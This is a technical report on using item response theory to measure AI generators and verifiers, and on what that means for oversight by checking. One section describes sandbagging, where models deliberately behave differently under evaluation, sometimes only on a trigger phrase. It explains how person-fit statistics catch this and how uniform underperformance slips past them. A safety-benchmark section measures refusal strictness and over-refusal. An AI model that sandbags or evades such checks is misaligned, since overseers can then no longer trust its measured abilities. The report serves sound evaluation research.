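# Modelling generator and verifier ability together with item response theory

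## What does item response theory measure, and how does it apply to answering and checking?

Item response theory is a family of statistical models for estimating, from one table of right and wrong answers, how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. Psychologists and education researchers developed it for human examinations, and large international school assessments such as PISA (the Programme for International Student Assessment) rely on it. AI researchers also use it because a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for AI systems, produces the same kind of table.

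Developers also use AI systems to judge answers, and many proposals for supervising very capable AI depend on those judgments being reliable. A single statistical model might include both an ability to produce answers and an ability to judge them. In item response theory, an item is a question or task.

### Separating ability from difficulty

Test results usually give the share of items that a test-taker got right. That share rises when the test-taker improves, but also when the test gets easier. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that scored 79.8% on problems from an American mathematics competition. That score is little help in predicting whether the model will solve a particular problem from the competition, even if we know the problem is very easy or very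 hard.

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, used to rely mainly on total scores. Classical test theory treats a person's total as a true score plus random error. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *Item Response Theory* that totals suit a test on which everyone answers the same items, but work less well or sometimes not at all when people answer different ones. AI evaluation often has this problem because two systems may have scores on different benchmarks, and developers keep replacing benchmarks that have become too easy.

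The simplest remedy is the model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each test-taker one number, the ability θ, and each item one number, the difficulty b, and puts both on the same scale:

logit P(right) = θ − b

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). A chance of 0.50 has a logit of 0, a chance of 0.73 has a logit of 1, and a chance of 0.27 has a logit of −1. Solving for the probability gives P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)). A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty of the item has an even chance, and every extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.72. For two test-takers and three items the model gives these chances:

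| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| θ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The weaker test-taker would average 50% on a test of items at b = 0, and the stronger one would average 27% on a test of items at b = 2. Comparing these averages would rank the two in the wrong order. On the logit scale, the gap between them is 1 whatever the item's difficulty.

Neither θ nor b is known beforehand, so researchers estimate both from the table of right and wrong answers, choosing the abilities and difficulties that make that table most probable. This assumes that a single ability accounts for a test-taker's whole pattern of answers and that, once that ability is known, success on one item gives no further information about success on another (local independence). Since the formula uses only the difference θ − b, the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, which matters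 more when a model has several scales. Chen and colleagues explain that, with accurate item difficulties, one can estimate a person's ability from a subset of the items.

Fitted difficulties often look sensible when you read the items. *Item Response Theory for NLP*, a tutorial by Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), includes items that ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Inferring that a child is eating candy from a sentence about a little girl eating a sucker has a difficulty of −2.74. Recognising that people watching a tournament in a stadium are not sitting outside on the grass is harder, at 0.51. The tutorial's hardest examples include a film review that annotators labelled negative despite its concession that the film "gets the job done" (1.78).

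### Discrimination, guessing and chess ratings

The Rasch model assumes that success rises equally steeply with ability on every item. The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, drops this assumption and gives each item a discrimination, a:

logit P(right) = a(θ − b)

With a = 2, the test-taker at θ = 1 has chances of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12 on the three items in the table above, so the items sharply separate strong from weak test-takers. With a = 0.5, the chances are 0.62, 0.50 and 0.38, and a right answer is much weaker evidence of high ability.

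The three-parameter model, or 3PL, adds a floor c for guessing:

P(right) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

On a multiple-choice item with four options, the guessing floor c might be 0.25. The test-taker at θ = 1 facing an item at b = 2 then has a 0.45 chance of answering correctly, compared with 0.27 under the Rasch model, and even a test-taker with very low ability gets a quarter of such items right. Both extensions come from work Allan Birnbaum published in 1968. The guessing floor matters a lot for checking, because a verdict can only be "correct" or "incorrect", so random guessing is right half the time.

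Readers who follow AI leaderboards will have met the same mathematics in another form. The Bradley–Terry model describes contests between pairs of players and gives each player a strength λ:

logit P(i beats j) = λᵢ − λⱼ

The Bradley-Terry formula becomes the Rasch model when the opponent is an item and a right answer counts as a win. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the Bradley-Terry model to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo, and reports that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the model in 1952. It also lists the model as a conditional form of the Rasch model. If exactly one of two test-takers got an item right, the odds that it was the first are e^(θ₁ − b) / e^(θ₂ − b). The difficulty b cancels, leaving e^(θ₁ − θ₂), which is the Bradley-Terry odds that the first test-taker beats the second.

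Elo ratings use this formula with other units. Player i's expected score against player j is 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)). *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) notes that the 10 and the 400 are historical conventions from chess. According to *ArtifactArena* (2026), a benchmark that ranks AI systems by the objects they design, one logit equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points, and a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. The ability gap of 1 in the table above is therefore about 174 Elo points. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) describes the predictive rules of Elo and Bradley–Terry as mathematically equivalent, but notes that Elo's method was designed for easy updates as new results come in, while statisticians have mostly used Bradley–Terry to estimate a ranking. For present purposes, Elo ratings and abilities in logits are the same sort of quantity,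 and studies of oversight report both.

### Generators, verifiers and their errors

A generator is a system that produces an answer to an item. A verifier is a system or person that accepts or rejects an answer without seeing the reference solution. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this setup in experiments with large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The verifier receives the problem and one response, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a verdict. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same setup but calls the generator a solver. One model can fill both roles, and can even check its own work.

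A verdict is itself right or wrong, so checking also yields a table to which one can fit a Rasch model. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies item response theory to AI graders in this way, with an ability for each grader and a difficulty for each response to be graded. But a single column of right and wrong verdicts conceals something, because a verifier can fail in two ways, by rejecting a right answer or by accepting a wrong one. Suppose a generator gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and a verifier goes through them (the counts are invented):

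| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, 54/60 = 0.90. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, 28/40 = 0.70. The false positive rate (FPR) is one minus the TNR, or 0.30. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and TNR, or 0.80.

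Plain accuracy would be 82%, but this measure overstates the ability of a careless verifier whenever most answers are right. A verifier that accepted every answer would score 60% here, but its TPR would be 1 and its TNR 0, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.50, the same as random guessing. The log diagnostic odds ratio, logit TPR minus logit FPR, also avoids this problem. It is 3.04 for the invented counts, and it is zero when the verifier accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. Because it is on the logit scale, it combines easily with Rasch-type models.

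Somebody who relies on the verifier wants to know its precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, which here is 54/66 = 0.82. Without any checking, 60% of the answers would have been right, so the verifier adds 22 percentage points. Lu and colleagues call this difference between precision and the generator's own accuracy verifier gain. They defined it for rejection sampling, in which the generator keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one, and tested it on 144 generator-verifier pairs with up to ten attempts per problem. Verifier gain predicted the real improvement, and did so better with ten attempts than with three, as expected, since its definition assumes unlimited attempts. Zhou, Xu and colleagues compute a closely related measure by finding the share of accepted answers that are right for each problem and then averaging over problems.

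Precision and gain depend on the generator as much as on the verifier. The odds that an accepted answer is right equal the odds that any answer is right, multiplied by TPR/FPR. In the example the generator's odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and TPR/FPR is 3, which gives odds of 4.5 and so the precision of 0.82. Keep the verifier's two rates as they are and change the generator:

| Generator's accuracy | Precision | Verifier gain |
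|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 6 points |
| 60% | 82% | 22 points |
| 20% | 43% | 23 points |
| 5% | 14% | 9 points |

When the generator is right only one time in twenty, most of what this fairly good verifier accepts is wrong. A real verifier's two rates will also vary with the item and the generator, which the last table does not reflect. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that verifiers recognise right answers more reliably on easy problems and catch the errors of weak generators more easily than those of strong ones.

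### Oversight by checking

Verification-based oversight means supervising an AI system by checking its outputs rather than producing them oneself. The case for it assumes that, for many tasks, people will find it easier to judge a result than to achieve it, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states explicitly as an assumption. If this is true, people can train and supervise systems on tasks they could not do themselves.

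Whether checking is easier than answering depends heavily on the task. In the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives sudoku as a clear example of a puzzle that is slow to solve but trivial to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. Preparation can make checking easier, as when a programmer writes a thorough set of tests and then runs any proposed program against them.

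Leike and colleagues make an exception for tasks such as yes-or-no questions, where the answer contains hardly anything to check. They argue that checking becomes easier than answering again once the user asks for an explanation along with the answer. The exception is a problem for anyone using benchmark data, since many benchmark items are multiple-choice questions.

Scalable oversight is the attempt to keep supervision reliable when the supervised system is more capable than its supervisor, which may be a person or a weaker AI system. The term's meaning has shifted a little. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) contrasts a 2016 definition, about making good use of limited human attention, with the definition in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), about systems that may outperform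 people at most of the relevant skills. Much of the research uses oversight to produce training signals, but once a system is in use, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

All of the verification measures above require someone to know which answers were right, and with a sufficiently capable system there may be no one who does. Bowman and colleagues worked around this with a design called sandwiching, which uses tasks where a model outperforms ordinary people but experts or an answer key can still determine the right answers. In their trial, people working with an unreliable AI assistant on two sets of hard questions scored about 10 percentage points higher than the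 assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) requires oversight to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the work it assesses. Under the Rasch model, a generator with ability θ = 5 would get 73% of items with difficulty b = 4 right, while an overseer with ability θ = 1 would get about 5% right. The overseer must still find the 27% that the generator got wrong. If judging an answer took the same ability as producing it, the overseer's verdicts would be close to worthless on the items where people most need them. If judging draws on a different ability, or if items that are hard to answer can still be easy to judge, oversight may stay reliable on items much too hard for the overseer to answer.

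The main question in this report is whether a model of this type can explain where oversight by checking works. Such a model would give each AI system a generator ability, θ, and a verifier ability, φ, and would let an item be hard to answer without being equally hard to judge. Fitted to enough data, it should show for which items and generators a given verifier's acceptance is still good evidence that an answer is correct. It could also fail, for instance if one ability accounts for both activities, or if success in checking depends on the particular pairing of generator and verifier in a way that two numbers can't capture. No single published study appears to have fitted the full model, so this report relies on studies that fitted or measured parts of it, and on working out what the equations imply.

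## How has item response theory been used to evaluate AI models, and how reliable are the estimates?

For about ten years, researchers have used the answering half of the joint generator-verifier model, which gives each system an ability θ and each item a difficulty b. In 2016 John Lalor, Hao Wu and Hong Yu used people's answers to calibrate a set of language questions, then placed an AI system on the resulting scale. In 2019 they proposed replacing the human test-takers with a crowd of neural networks. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), Land and Bikel observe that machine learning researchers commonly use item response theory to measure the items rather than the test-takers. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), most applications to language models use the standard one-, two- and three-parameter models.

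### Asking fewer questions

A full benchmark run can take days, and much of that time goes on questions whose outcome is nearly certain. Fisher information measures how much one answer is worth for estimating θ. Under the 2PL model it is

I(θ) = a² P(1 − P)

where P is the test-taker's chance of answering correctly. With a = 1, an item on which the test-taker has an even chance is worth 0.25, and an item it would get right 95% of the time is worth about 0.05. It takes about five of the easy items to learn as much as from one well-matched item. An adaptive test picks the item with the most information at the current estimate of θ, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats.

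Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted 2PL models to the answers of 102 language models on six benchmarks. They then tested six other models at successive points in their training. To see whether a short test measured something real, they used the result on one benchmark to predict a model's rank on another benchmark of the same skill. The average distance between predicted and actual rank was as follows (lower is better):

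| Items per benchmark | Random items, plain accuracy | Random items, estimated θ | Adaptive items, estimated θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Adaptive selection lost most of its advantage over random selection by 500 items, but it still halved the random variation between one training checkpoint and the next. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the adaptive test did better than random selection on both measures with one-fiftieth as many items.

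Hofmann and colleagues note that an item's difficulty can't be estimated if none of the 102 models solved it, so all such items get the same maximum difficulty. This matters for oversight because a new model stronger than the original 102 will quickly reach these items, which the test can't distinguish by difficulty. They recommend refitting regularly with new results.

### Predicting difficulty and finding wrong answer keys

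Calibrating a new item normally requires responses from many models. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, instead predicted difficulty from the question's text. They used a language model, Llama-3-8B, to convert each question into a list of 4,096 numbers, then fitted a linear formula from those numbers to difficulty. The data covered 172 models and 217,268 questions from 22 datasets. Predicted difficulties forecast answers about as well as directly fitted ones. This is attractive for oversight because the prediction needs neither an answer key nor any responses to the new question.

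They also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. The questions missed the target by about 0.15 on average, though that figure is based on the difficulty predictor's estimates. Results were weaker but still favourable when real models answered the new questions. Among eight models not used in the calibration, abilities estimated from the generated questions correlated at 0.81 with abilities estimated from the originals.

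Truong and colleagues caution that the model's predictive success came more from its estimates of question difficulty than from its estimates of system ability. With a single ability estimate per system across all 22 datasets, the model predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.83. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one.) Estimating a separate ability for each system on each dataset raised the AUC only to 0.87.

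Some items look hard because the answer key is wrong. Land and Bikel search for them with a fourth parameter, d, which lets success level off below certainty:

P(right) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

The method fits each item twice, with different values of d, the limit that the chance of matching the answer key approaches as ability grows. With d = 1, the chance rises towards certainty. With d = 0, it falls towards zero from c, its value for the weakest models. If the falling curve fits better, the item is suspect, because the strongest models are the least likely to match its key.

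They applied this to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong keys. In one benchmark, the preferred answer about Japanese business etiquette stated that "women are expected to take the lead in business meetings". Of all 874 items on the list of suspicious items, 81% were wrong or had no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the items not on the list.

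A much simpler rule, ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagree with the key, reached 91.5% in the top 200, so most of the signal comes from disagreement between strong models and the key. Land and Bikel also used strong models to decide which keys were wrong, with GPT-5.4 combining several models' judgments, so a mistake that strong models share could be counted as an error in the key. For GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, they assumed that every key was right because judging them takes specialist knowledge. The method is therefore hardest to validate on questions that need such knowledge, where oversight is also hardest.

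Wrong answer keys would also distort measurements of verifier ability. If a generator gives the correct answer but the key is wrong, a verifier that correctly accepts the answer is recorded as producing a false positive.

### From easy questions to hard ones

A scaling law predicts a model's performance from the resources used to build it, usually the amount of training computation. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) found that ability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation. They put this predicted ability into the 2PL formula to predict success on each question. Their data covered 6,612 checkpoints and 37,682 questions, or about 249 million checkpoint-question pairs. A Rasch model describes these pairs with about 44,000 parameters, one ability per checkpoint and one difficulty per question.

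The same parameters give the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − P)^k. A generator with a 5% chance of answering an item correctly has a 92% chance of producing at least one right answer in 50 attempts, but a verifier still has to recognise it among the wrong ones.

Truong and colleagues then estimated abilities from only the easier part of a benchmark and forecast performance on the harder part. In the cases they show, the forecasts closely tracked the real curves, including from one year's American mathematics competition to the next. This is encouraging for extrapolating to harder tasks, but the researchers took the difficulties of the hard questions from other models' answers, and that information isn't available for a task that no system has yet done. The method also found no usable trend on three of the ten benchmarks, which Truong and colleagues attribute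 to the questions being too alike. Fitted difficulties on one of the three, BoolQ, had a standard deviation of 0.19, against 0.55 on the science benchmark ARC Challenge.

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested how training on items of one difficulty affects performance on items of another, which is a separate question from whether results on easy items can forecast results on hard ones. They estimated Rasch difficulties for six datasets from leaderboard results, with more than 4,300 models per dataset, and split each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty. They then trained language models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring groups, and the benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. Across a large gap, the trained model sometimes did worse than before training.

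Kordi and colleagues also compared these difficulties with human measures such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak, and the strongest was 0.56, between fitted difficulty and answer length in the mathematics dataset MATH. In MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, longer answers went with easier items (−0.28). The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and at −0.08 in MATH. Difficulty fitted to AI systems would be a poor guide to what a human overseer finds hard. Psychometricians call this kind of mismatch between groups differential item functioning.

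### What safety benchmarks measure

Researchers can apply item response theory to safety benchmarks by treating the rewarded behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, as the right answer. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues did this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), using eight benchmarks and 192 language models. They fitted a 2PL model to each benchmark separately, then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations among the models' abilities on the eight benchmarks.

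A single trait accounted for 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Three traits accounted for 77%:

- Refusal strictness put two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, at one end and OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, at the other.
- Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.
- Contextual harm, which came from AdvBench and the health benchmark Health-ORSC, correlated at 0.65 with refusal strictness.

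A model can score well on HarmBench by refusing a lot, much as a verifier can reach a perfect true positive rate by accepting everything. The number of traits is less certain than their broad pattern. One version of the statistical test supported two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that they cannot cleanly settle from their data whether there are two or three.

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, estimates several abilities at once from individual items. The usual multidimensional model gives an item a separate slope for each ability:

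logit P(right) = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d

Here d is the item's overall difficulty rather than a ceiling on success. BenchMIRT was trained on data from 100 models and 16 benchmarks, with no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. It recovered two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety, and most benchmarks aligned with the dimension that fit their stated purpose. BBQ, a test of social bias, was an exception. It correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and −0.06 with safety, so a poor BBQ score may reflect a model's reasoning more than its prejudice. WMDP, on which models score higher if they lack dangerous knowledge, correlated at −0.89 with reasoning.

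BenchMIRT predicted 79% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 70% for a method that used only a model's average on the benchmark, but the plain average was slightly better for ranking models on held-out items. Ai2 also notes that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. This also applies to any attempt to find separate abilities for answering and checking.

### Catching models that behave differently under test

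A model might recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, for example by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Item response theory offers a check because it predicts the whole pattern of answers. For example, a model with ability θ = 0 has a 0.78 probability of getting an easy item (b = −2) right and a hard item (b = 2) wrong, but a 0.014 probability of the reverse, even though both patterns give the same total score. Person-fit statistics combine such evidence over a whole test. A common one, l_z, takes the log-probability of the observed answers, subtracts its expected value at the estimated ability, and divides by its standard deviation.

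Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried l_z on models that they had told to be as cautious as possible because of an evaluation. Some instructions applied to every item, others only to the model's weakest category of harm or to requests containing a trigger phrase. The added caution raised the models' estimated safety, whereas sandbagging on a capability test would lower the estimate. The l_z cutoff would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

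| Where the model changed its behaviour | Flagged by l_z |
|---|---|
| Its weakest category only | 90% |
| Requests with a trigger phrase | 97% |
| Every item | 35% |

When a model changes its behaviour on every item, this mostly shifts its estimated ability and leaves its response pattern plausible. Comparing the result of a 40-item test with an earlier estimate of the same model's ability flagged 84% of such cases. Combining this comparison with the check on response patterns caught 94–97% of cases of every kind, with a false alarm rate that must be at least 10%.

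The comparison needs an earlier estimate from when the model was behaving normally, because a model that had underperformed evenly from the start would look like a weaker model. The experiments also used models following a simple instruction, and the researchers warn that models trained to deceive might vary their answers more cleverly. The danger for oversight by checking is that a generator or verifier may be able to perform better than its measured ability when it has a reason to.

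### Few models, many items

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, examined how well the usual estimation tools cope with AI data. Human testing typically has many test-takers and a modest number of items. Benchmarks have far more items and fewer test-takers, whose abilities may be skewed or bunched into clusters. Jiang and colleagues took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated tables of answers under three common item response models. Because they had set the true values themselves, they could see how far each estimate was off. They covered 18,000 conditions and compared four tools:

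- Marginal maximum likelihood estimates the items while averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many sets of parameter values that are plausible given the data.
- Variational inference replaces that slow sampling with a simpler approximation.
- A neural "pseudo-Siamese" estimator, the design proposed in *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025), trains a network to produce the abilities and item parameters.

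The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. AI evaluation often combines a large benchmark with a small, uneven set of models, so neither kind can be assumed to work well. The neural estimator also gives single values without margins of error, which *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds afterwards.

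The basic difficulty is that each item has only as many answers as there are models. Suppose we already knew every model's ability. The standard error of a Rasch difficulty would then be about 1/√(ΣP(1 − P)), summing over the models. If every model has the same chance on the item, this gives the following values in logits:

| Models | 50% chance of success | 5% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
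| 100 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Adding items makes the ability estimates more precise but does not improve these figures. The difficulty estimates are least certain for the hardest items, where help with oversight would be most useful. If each of 24 models has a 1% chance of solving an item, there is a 79% probability that none solves it, in which case its estimated difficulty is infinite.

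Discrimination is even harder to estimate reliably. If all the stronger models solve an item and all the weaker ones fail it, the best-fitting curve is infinitely steep. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which had 24 models, used priors (assumptions that pull extreme estimates back towards ordinary values) to keep its fits stable, but acknowledges that they don't remove the shortage of data.

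Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how priors affect estimates of item discrimination. They split their models into two halves, found the 25 most discriminating items in one half, and fitted the same items again in the other. On HarmBench, these items kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination without priors and 76% with them. Adaptive tests favour items with high estimated discrimination, so they tend to pick items whose discrimination was overestimated by chance.

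Researchers disagree about how many item parameters such data can support. In the 2025 study of 172 models, Truong and colleagues found that the 2PL and 3PL models predicted no better than Rasch, and blamed the small number of test-takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected equal discrimination on all eight of their benchmarks. Both findings can hold, because items may differ in discrimination even when the estimates are too noisy to improve predictions.

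Joint maximum likelihood, which estimates abilities and difficulties together, adds a bias of its own. Suppose a test has two items with difficulties b₁ and b₂. Models that solve both or neither carry no information about which item is harder. Among models that solve exactly one, the proportion that solve item 1 has a logit of b₂ − b₁ under the Rasch model. The joint method places each of these models halfway between the two difficulties, which implies a logit of only (b₂ − b₁)/2, so it must double the estimated gap to match the data. Adding models doesn't remove the bias, because each adds another unknown ability. With k items, the method exaggerates gaps in difficulty by a factor of roughly k/(k − 1), which is negligible on a long benchmark. But θ and b play symmetrical roles in the Rasch formula, so using few models exaggerates gaps in ability in the same way. With 12 models, those gaps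 would be about 9% too wide.

Difficulty estimates can agree closely when the sample of models is large. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used variational inference to fit MMLU item difficulties separately on two random sets of 500 models, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99. However, the 1,000 leaderboard entries included 869 distinct checkpoints and only 50 combinations of model family and size. Many of the models in the two sets were closely related, so the agreement does not show that the same items would be hard for a different kind of model.

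### Using probabilities instead of right and wrong

On a multiple-choice item, one can often read the probability a language model assigns to the correct option. This distinguishes a model at 0.51 from one at 0.99, even though both would choose that option. In simulations by Truong and colleagues for *Item Response Scaling Laws*, known probabilities from two test-takers were enough to estimate Rasch difficulties almost perfectly, while estimates from right-or-wrong answers required at least 64 test-takers. This was close to a best case, since the simulated models followed the Rasch formula exactly and the noise in their probabilities had a standard deviation of only 0.01.

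Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combined right-or-wrong answers and probabilities in one 2PL model. Their method treats a probability as a fractional answer, so 0.7 counts as seven tenths of a right answer. In their simulations, the error in item parameters shrank in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of models, with either kind of data, but it was always smaller with probabilities. When they started with 100 models with right-or-wrong data, adding 50 models with probabilities helped slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong data. Adding a few models with right-or-wrong data to a set with probabilities at first made the estimates worse, because the method gave the noisier answers equal weight.

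The method assumes that the probability a model assigns to the right option equals its chance of answering correctly, which can easily be false. A model that assigns a probability of 0.4 to the right option and 0.2 to each of three wrong options will be right every time if it always picks the likeliest option. Takayama and Shimizu also saw this kind of discrepancy in MMLU data for 22 models that appeared on two leaderboards. Ability estimates tended to be higher on the leaderboard that recorded right and wrong answers than on the one that recorded probabilities, and turning the probabilities into choices removed much of the difference.

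The analysis covered 6,544 model entries in all. Even so, 121 of the 270 high school mathematics items had an estimated discrimination of zero, meaning that success on them was unrelated to ability as the item response model measured it. The difficulty of such an item has no stable value.

Many commercial systems don't provide these probabilities, and a model that reasons at length before answering has no simple probability to read off at the start. An alternative is to run each model on the same item repeatedly. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models up to 32 times on each item of their non-agentic benchmarks (those that don't require a model to use tools to carry out tasks). They chose models from across the range of ability, and found that leaving one model out made little difference to the estimated difficulties.

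Testing those 12 models repeatedly measures them more precisely, but, as Takayama and Shimizu stress, it does not add independent models. Suppose each model's strengths and weaknesses on particular items, beyond what its overall ability predicts, have a standard deviation of 1 logit. An item's estimated difficulty for models in general will then typically be off by about 1/√12, or 0.29 logits, however many times the 12 models try it.

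## How can the ability to judge answers be measured?

Item response theory can describe judges as well as answerers. The test-taker is then the judge, and each item is an answer to a question. One exam question therefore supplies as many items as there are answers to it, and some of these may be much harder to judge than others. A judge that misreads the question will tend to misjudge all the answers to it, which violates the assumption of local independence.

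Some researchers mark each verdict against an answer key and estimate the judge's ability from the marks. Others use no key and model the scores or preferences that judges give. These methods measure different things, and several can't distinguish a skilled judge from a merely consistent one.

### Marking each verdict right or wrong

In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Longwei Cong, Sonja Hahn and colleagues had 17 freely downloadable language models grade students' short answers to science questions. The answers came from two datasets, SciEntsBank, which covers many science topics, and Beetle, which covers basic electricity and electronics. Experts had given each answer one of five labels: correct, partially correct or incomplete, contradictory, irrelevant, or outside the subject. A model's grade counted as right if it matched the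 expert's label.

The models saw a reference answer alongside the student's, which made their task easier than a verifier's. The results therefore measure how well the models compare an answer with a key, rather than how well they judge an answer without one.

The researchers extended the Rasch model with one term:

logit P(right label) = φ − δ + u

Here φ is the grader's ability and δ is the difficulty of grading that answer. The term u is the grader's deviation on the question, shared by all the answers to it, and allows for a grader that handles one question unusually well or badly. The model doesn't give each answer its own discrimination, because that would add another parameter for every answer.

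The researchers checked the estimates in two ways. To test parameter recovery, they simulated new verdicts from the fitted model, fitted the model again, and compared the new estimates with the values that had produced the simulated data. They also split the real data in half, dividing the answers to check the abilities and the graders to check the difficulties. The correlations were:

| | SciEntsBank | Beetle |
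|---|---|---|
| Grader ability, simulated verdicts | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Response difficulty, simulated verdicts | 0.896 | 0.895 |
| Grader ability, halves of the answers | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Response difficulty, halves of the graders | 0.791 | 0.786 |

As with benchmark items, the difficulties are less stable than the abilities, because each answer received only 17 verdicts. In the simulations, the typical error in a difficulty was about 0.50 logits, close to the 0.49 that the standard error formula gives for 17 test-takers with an even chance of success. The split halves are a more convincing check than the simulations, which show only that the method works if the model is true.

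A grading ability estimated precisely on one dataset may not predict ability on another. The paper doesn't report the correlation between abilities on SciEntsBank and Beetle, but calculating it from the published estimates gives about 0.60. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, was the worst grader on SciEntsBank (−1.12) but slightly above average on Beetle (0.11).

The abilities also add little to plain accuracy here. On SciEntsBank, they rank the 17 graders in the same order as accuracy does, because a Rasch model always ranks judges by their number of right verdicts when they have all seen the same items.

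### Why accuracy falls on "hard" answers

The researchers next sorted the answers into five equal groups by estimated difficulty and measured each grader's accuracy in every group. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest. In the hardest group on SciEntsBank, Gemma-3-12B graded 16.6% of the answers correctly and Llama-3.1-8B graded 2.1% correctly.

Part of this decline arises because the same verdicts were used to estimate difficulty and to measure accuracy. An answer lands in the hardest group because most of the graders misjudged it. If 17 graders tossed coins, no answer would be harder than any other. Yet if we sorted the answers by how many graders were right, accuracy would still fall from 67% in the easiest fifth to 33% in the hardest. A fairer test would estimate difficulty from some of the graders and measure accuracy with the rest. The split-half correlation of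 0.79 suggests that a real decline would remain, but it would be smaller.

The study also found that graders' accuracy declines at different rates, and that these rates correlate at 0.84 across the two datasets, which is harder to attribute to chance. However, the model gives every grader the same slope on the logit scale. If accuracy declines at different rates for two graders of equal ability, the model needs another parameter for each grader.

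### Skill and leniency in a single number

A bigger problem for oversight is that one ability per judge leaves out leniency, the tendency to accept answers whether they are right or wrong. Consider two verifiers. The lenient one accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 50% of wrong ones, while the balanced one gets 70% right in both cases. Their accuracy depends on the mix of answers:

| Share of answers that are right | Lenient verifier | Balanced verifier |
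|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 70% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 10% | 54% | 70% |

If we fitted a Rasch model to these verdicts, the lenient verifier would appear more able in the first case and less able in the last. With the even mix, the two verifiers would have the same estimated ability, although they make very different mistakes.

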